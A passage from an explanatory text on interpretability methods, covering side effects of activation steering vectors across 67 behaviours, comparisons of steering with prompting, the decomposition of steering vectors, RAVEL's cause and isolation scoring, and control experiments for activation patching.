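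The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues tested the benefit for new classes only in simple synthetic settings, and they have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. For example, activating the third unit doesn't matter to someone who only wants the circuit to answer A.

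Making a vector more natural can also make it harder to isolate a feature. If two features usually rise together, a natural vector with a high value of one will tend to have a high value of the other. The penalty keeps the second feature at its intended value if the researcher's algorithm includes that feature, but otherwise a more natural patch may well change it more.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

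A steering vector may change much more than its target behaviour, even when the model's text stays fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

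They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to borderline harmful requests, with four replies per prompt at each strength. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each vector and behaviour, the slope of the score against steering strength gives one entry in a matrix of effects.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, and the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first on the replies it rescored.

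One dimension, running from elaborate to terse replies, accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix of side effects. Differences in reply length explain at most 19 percent of the measured effects, so the judge was not simply giving longer replies higher scores.

Many effects are also asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. If each behaviour has a single direction, overlap between the directions can't explain this, because overlap is symmetric. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity of the steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A vector's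 similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much it would affect refusal. Checking that a steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other behaviours is therefore not enough to establish that it affects only its target behaviour.

They had more success when they used unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer would spread to a later one, and read the result with linear probes. In 68 to 78 percent of cases, this correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

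But not every entry in the matrix is a sign of fat-handedness. If concise replies leave less room for explanation, steering towards conciseness will reduce explanation *through* its target. Woodward's definition of an intervention allows this, because the conciseness causes the loss of explanation. The matrix doesn't distinguish such effects from those the vector produces by directly changing other features. One way to distinguish them is to produce the target behaviour by other means and see whether the same side effects follow.

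### Steering compared with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a rough comparison of this kind. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and scored how clearly the replies expressed each of up to 500 concepts. They also measured other properties, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematical reasoning, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and combined eleven such measures into one score for side effects.

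No activation steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than the best prompting method did without causing more side effects. The most effective method on the 9-billion-parameter model raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalized side-effect measures. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew with the intended effect.

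The simple difference between averages is the most informative case, because many interpretability experiments use it. On the smaller model, with English prompts, the results were as follows, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

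Steering expressed the concept less and damaged the replies more. The extra damage is therefore hard to attribute to expressing the concept, and probably comes from other changes the vector makes. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the gain from the difference vector stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose to 0.61. So a vector can keep its intended effect on new inputs while its side effects get worse.

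Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering vectors, these gains disappeared or became losses. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, both directions would presumably have similar effects, so this result suggests that other concepts are mixed into the vectors.

The comparison is limited because both models belong to one family, most methods intervened at a single layer, and the overall score weights very different kinds of damage equally. Prompting also can't replace steering as a test of what a direction does, because a prompt changes many features at once. But the network computes all the resulting activations itself, which may be why prompting damages the replies less.

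### Taking a steering vector apart

If a steering vector mixes several concepts, a researcher can try to separate them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, matched each activation vector from one set of replies with the most similar vector from a contrasting set and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the thousands of differences. Its decoder directions are candidates for the steering vector's parts. They steered the model with each direction and had a language model describe how the replies changed, to find out what that direction does.

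They applied the method to two models at two depths. One experiment contrasted harmful replies with safe ones, and another contrasted medical text with general instructions. The vector for harmful replies contained parts related to rejecting requests, and removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The average difference between harmful and safe replies is therefore not a pure direction for harmfulness.

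The method narrows an intervention but doesn't guarantee that it changes only one feature. Hiramatsu and colleagues use "disentangled" to mean that each part has a consistent interpretation, not that the parts are independent. They keep only parts that language models judge to be relevant and distinct, so the result depends partly on those models' judgments. If two concepts always occur together in the chosen replies, the differences provide no way to separate them.

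### Scoring the target and everything else

Some benchmarks test whether a patch changes one attribute and leaves others alone. The best known is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which is built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher claims that some feature represents a city's continent. The test copies the feature's value from a sentence about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The model should then output "Asia", but after the same patch on "People in Paris speak", it should still output "French".

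The *cause* score is the proportion of patches that change the target attribute to the source's value. The *isolation* score is the proportion that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Isolation)

A patch that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its final score is 0.5. A patch that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also scores 0.5, because its cause score is 1 and its isolation score is 0. Only scores well above 0.5 suggest that a method has separated the attributes. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on new cities and new prompts. In Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others.

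More recent results show partial separation. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the test to sparse autoencoders by training a mask that selects which latents to copy. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, averaged over five training runs, so about three in ten patches failed to change the target and about a quarter of the checks on other attributes failed.

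Some attributes are harder to separate than others. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region of activation space they fall in. Using only the centers of those regions, it reached an accuracy of 86 percent for continent, 64 percent for language and 59 percent for country. The result for country is weak, because half of the questions in the standard version of this test concern the target attribute, according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), so a patch that did nothing would get about half of the questions right.

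A good score doesn't show that the learned directions are features of the network. Shi and colleagues describe a control by Korznikov and colleagues, who left part of an autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. On RAVEL these autoencoders scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The learned directions did seem to matter on a different test, which measures whether editing a few latents can control the name task in GPT-2 Small. On that test, autoencoders with random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones.

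Flexible methods need similar caution. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a nonlinear map outperformed distributed alignment search in a competition that included RAVEL. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that nonlinear maps can match an algorithm even to a network with random weights, so a higher score may reflect the map more than the model.

The isolation score can also penalize genuine effects. A city's country determines its continent. If a network works out the continent from the country, a clean change from France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia, which would lower the isolation score for country. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may not be fully separable in a model, and they treat evidence of this as a finding about how the model organizes knowledge.

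### What each control rules out

Patching along random directions tests whether *any* disturbance would have produced the effect. In the name task, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* compares three patches on the same attention heads, with a learned subspace scoring 80.1 percent, the whole vector 77.2 percent and a random subspace 40.5 percent. Without the random-subspace score, a reader might credit the learned subspace with the full 80 percent. For another variable in the same task, an unpatched run scored within a point of the maximum, so that comparison is also necessary.

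Random directions can be too weak a control. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions have an overlap of only about 0.03, so moving along a random direction barely changes any particular feature. Yang and colleagues include a stricter control that shuffles the labels of the training examples before computing the difference between averages. This keeps the data and the procedure but removes the concept. If the shuffled vector worked as well as the real one, the effect would come from the procedure.

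Matching the size of the changes ensures that one patch doesn't work better only because it moves the activations further. In the toy network with w = (1, 1), moving h from (1, 1) to (2, 0) is as large a change as the direction patch to (2, 2), but it keeps the feature value at 2. If the output is 3h₁ + 3h₂, the direction patch raises it from 6 to 12 and the move to (2, 0) leaves it at 6. If the output is 4h₁ − 2h₂, the direction patch raises it from 2 to 4, so the feature has an effect, but the move to (2, 0) has a larger one, raising the output to 8. Shuffled vectors also need to be matched in size, because the difference between two random halves of a dataset is usually short.

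Using several source inputs tests whether the effect came from something peculiar to one of them. If activations from the Louvre prompt change the answer to "Paris", the cause might be that the Louvre is a museum. Patches from prompts about the Eiffel Tower and Notre-Dame would help rule this out. But this control works only for patches that copy more than the feature value. A direction patch copies only that value, so every source with z = 4 turns (1, 1) into the same vector, (2, 2). To vary the rest of the vector, the researcher has to patch into several prompts instead.

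A researcher can rule out a particular confounder by measuring that feature before and after the patch, holding it fixed, or asking the model about it, as RAVEL does. These checks cover only the features someone thought to include. Ong and colleagues' list of 67 behaviours is unusually long, but a language model may represent tens of thousands of features. Holding enough of them fixed would prevent the target from changing at all.

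None of these controls holds the realizer fixed, because one activation vector can't have two values of the same feature. The random, shuffled and matched controls each replace h with another vector, and so does every patch from a new source. They can still show that some differences between vectors matter and others don't.
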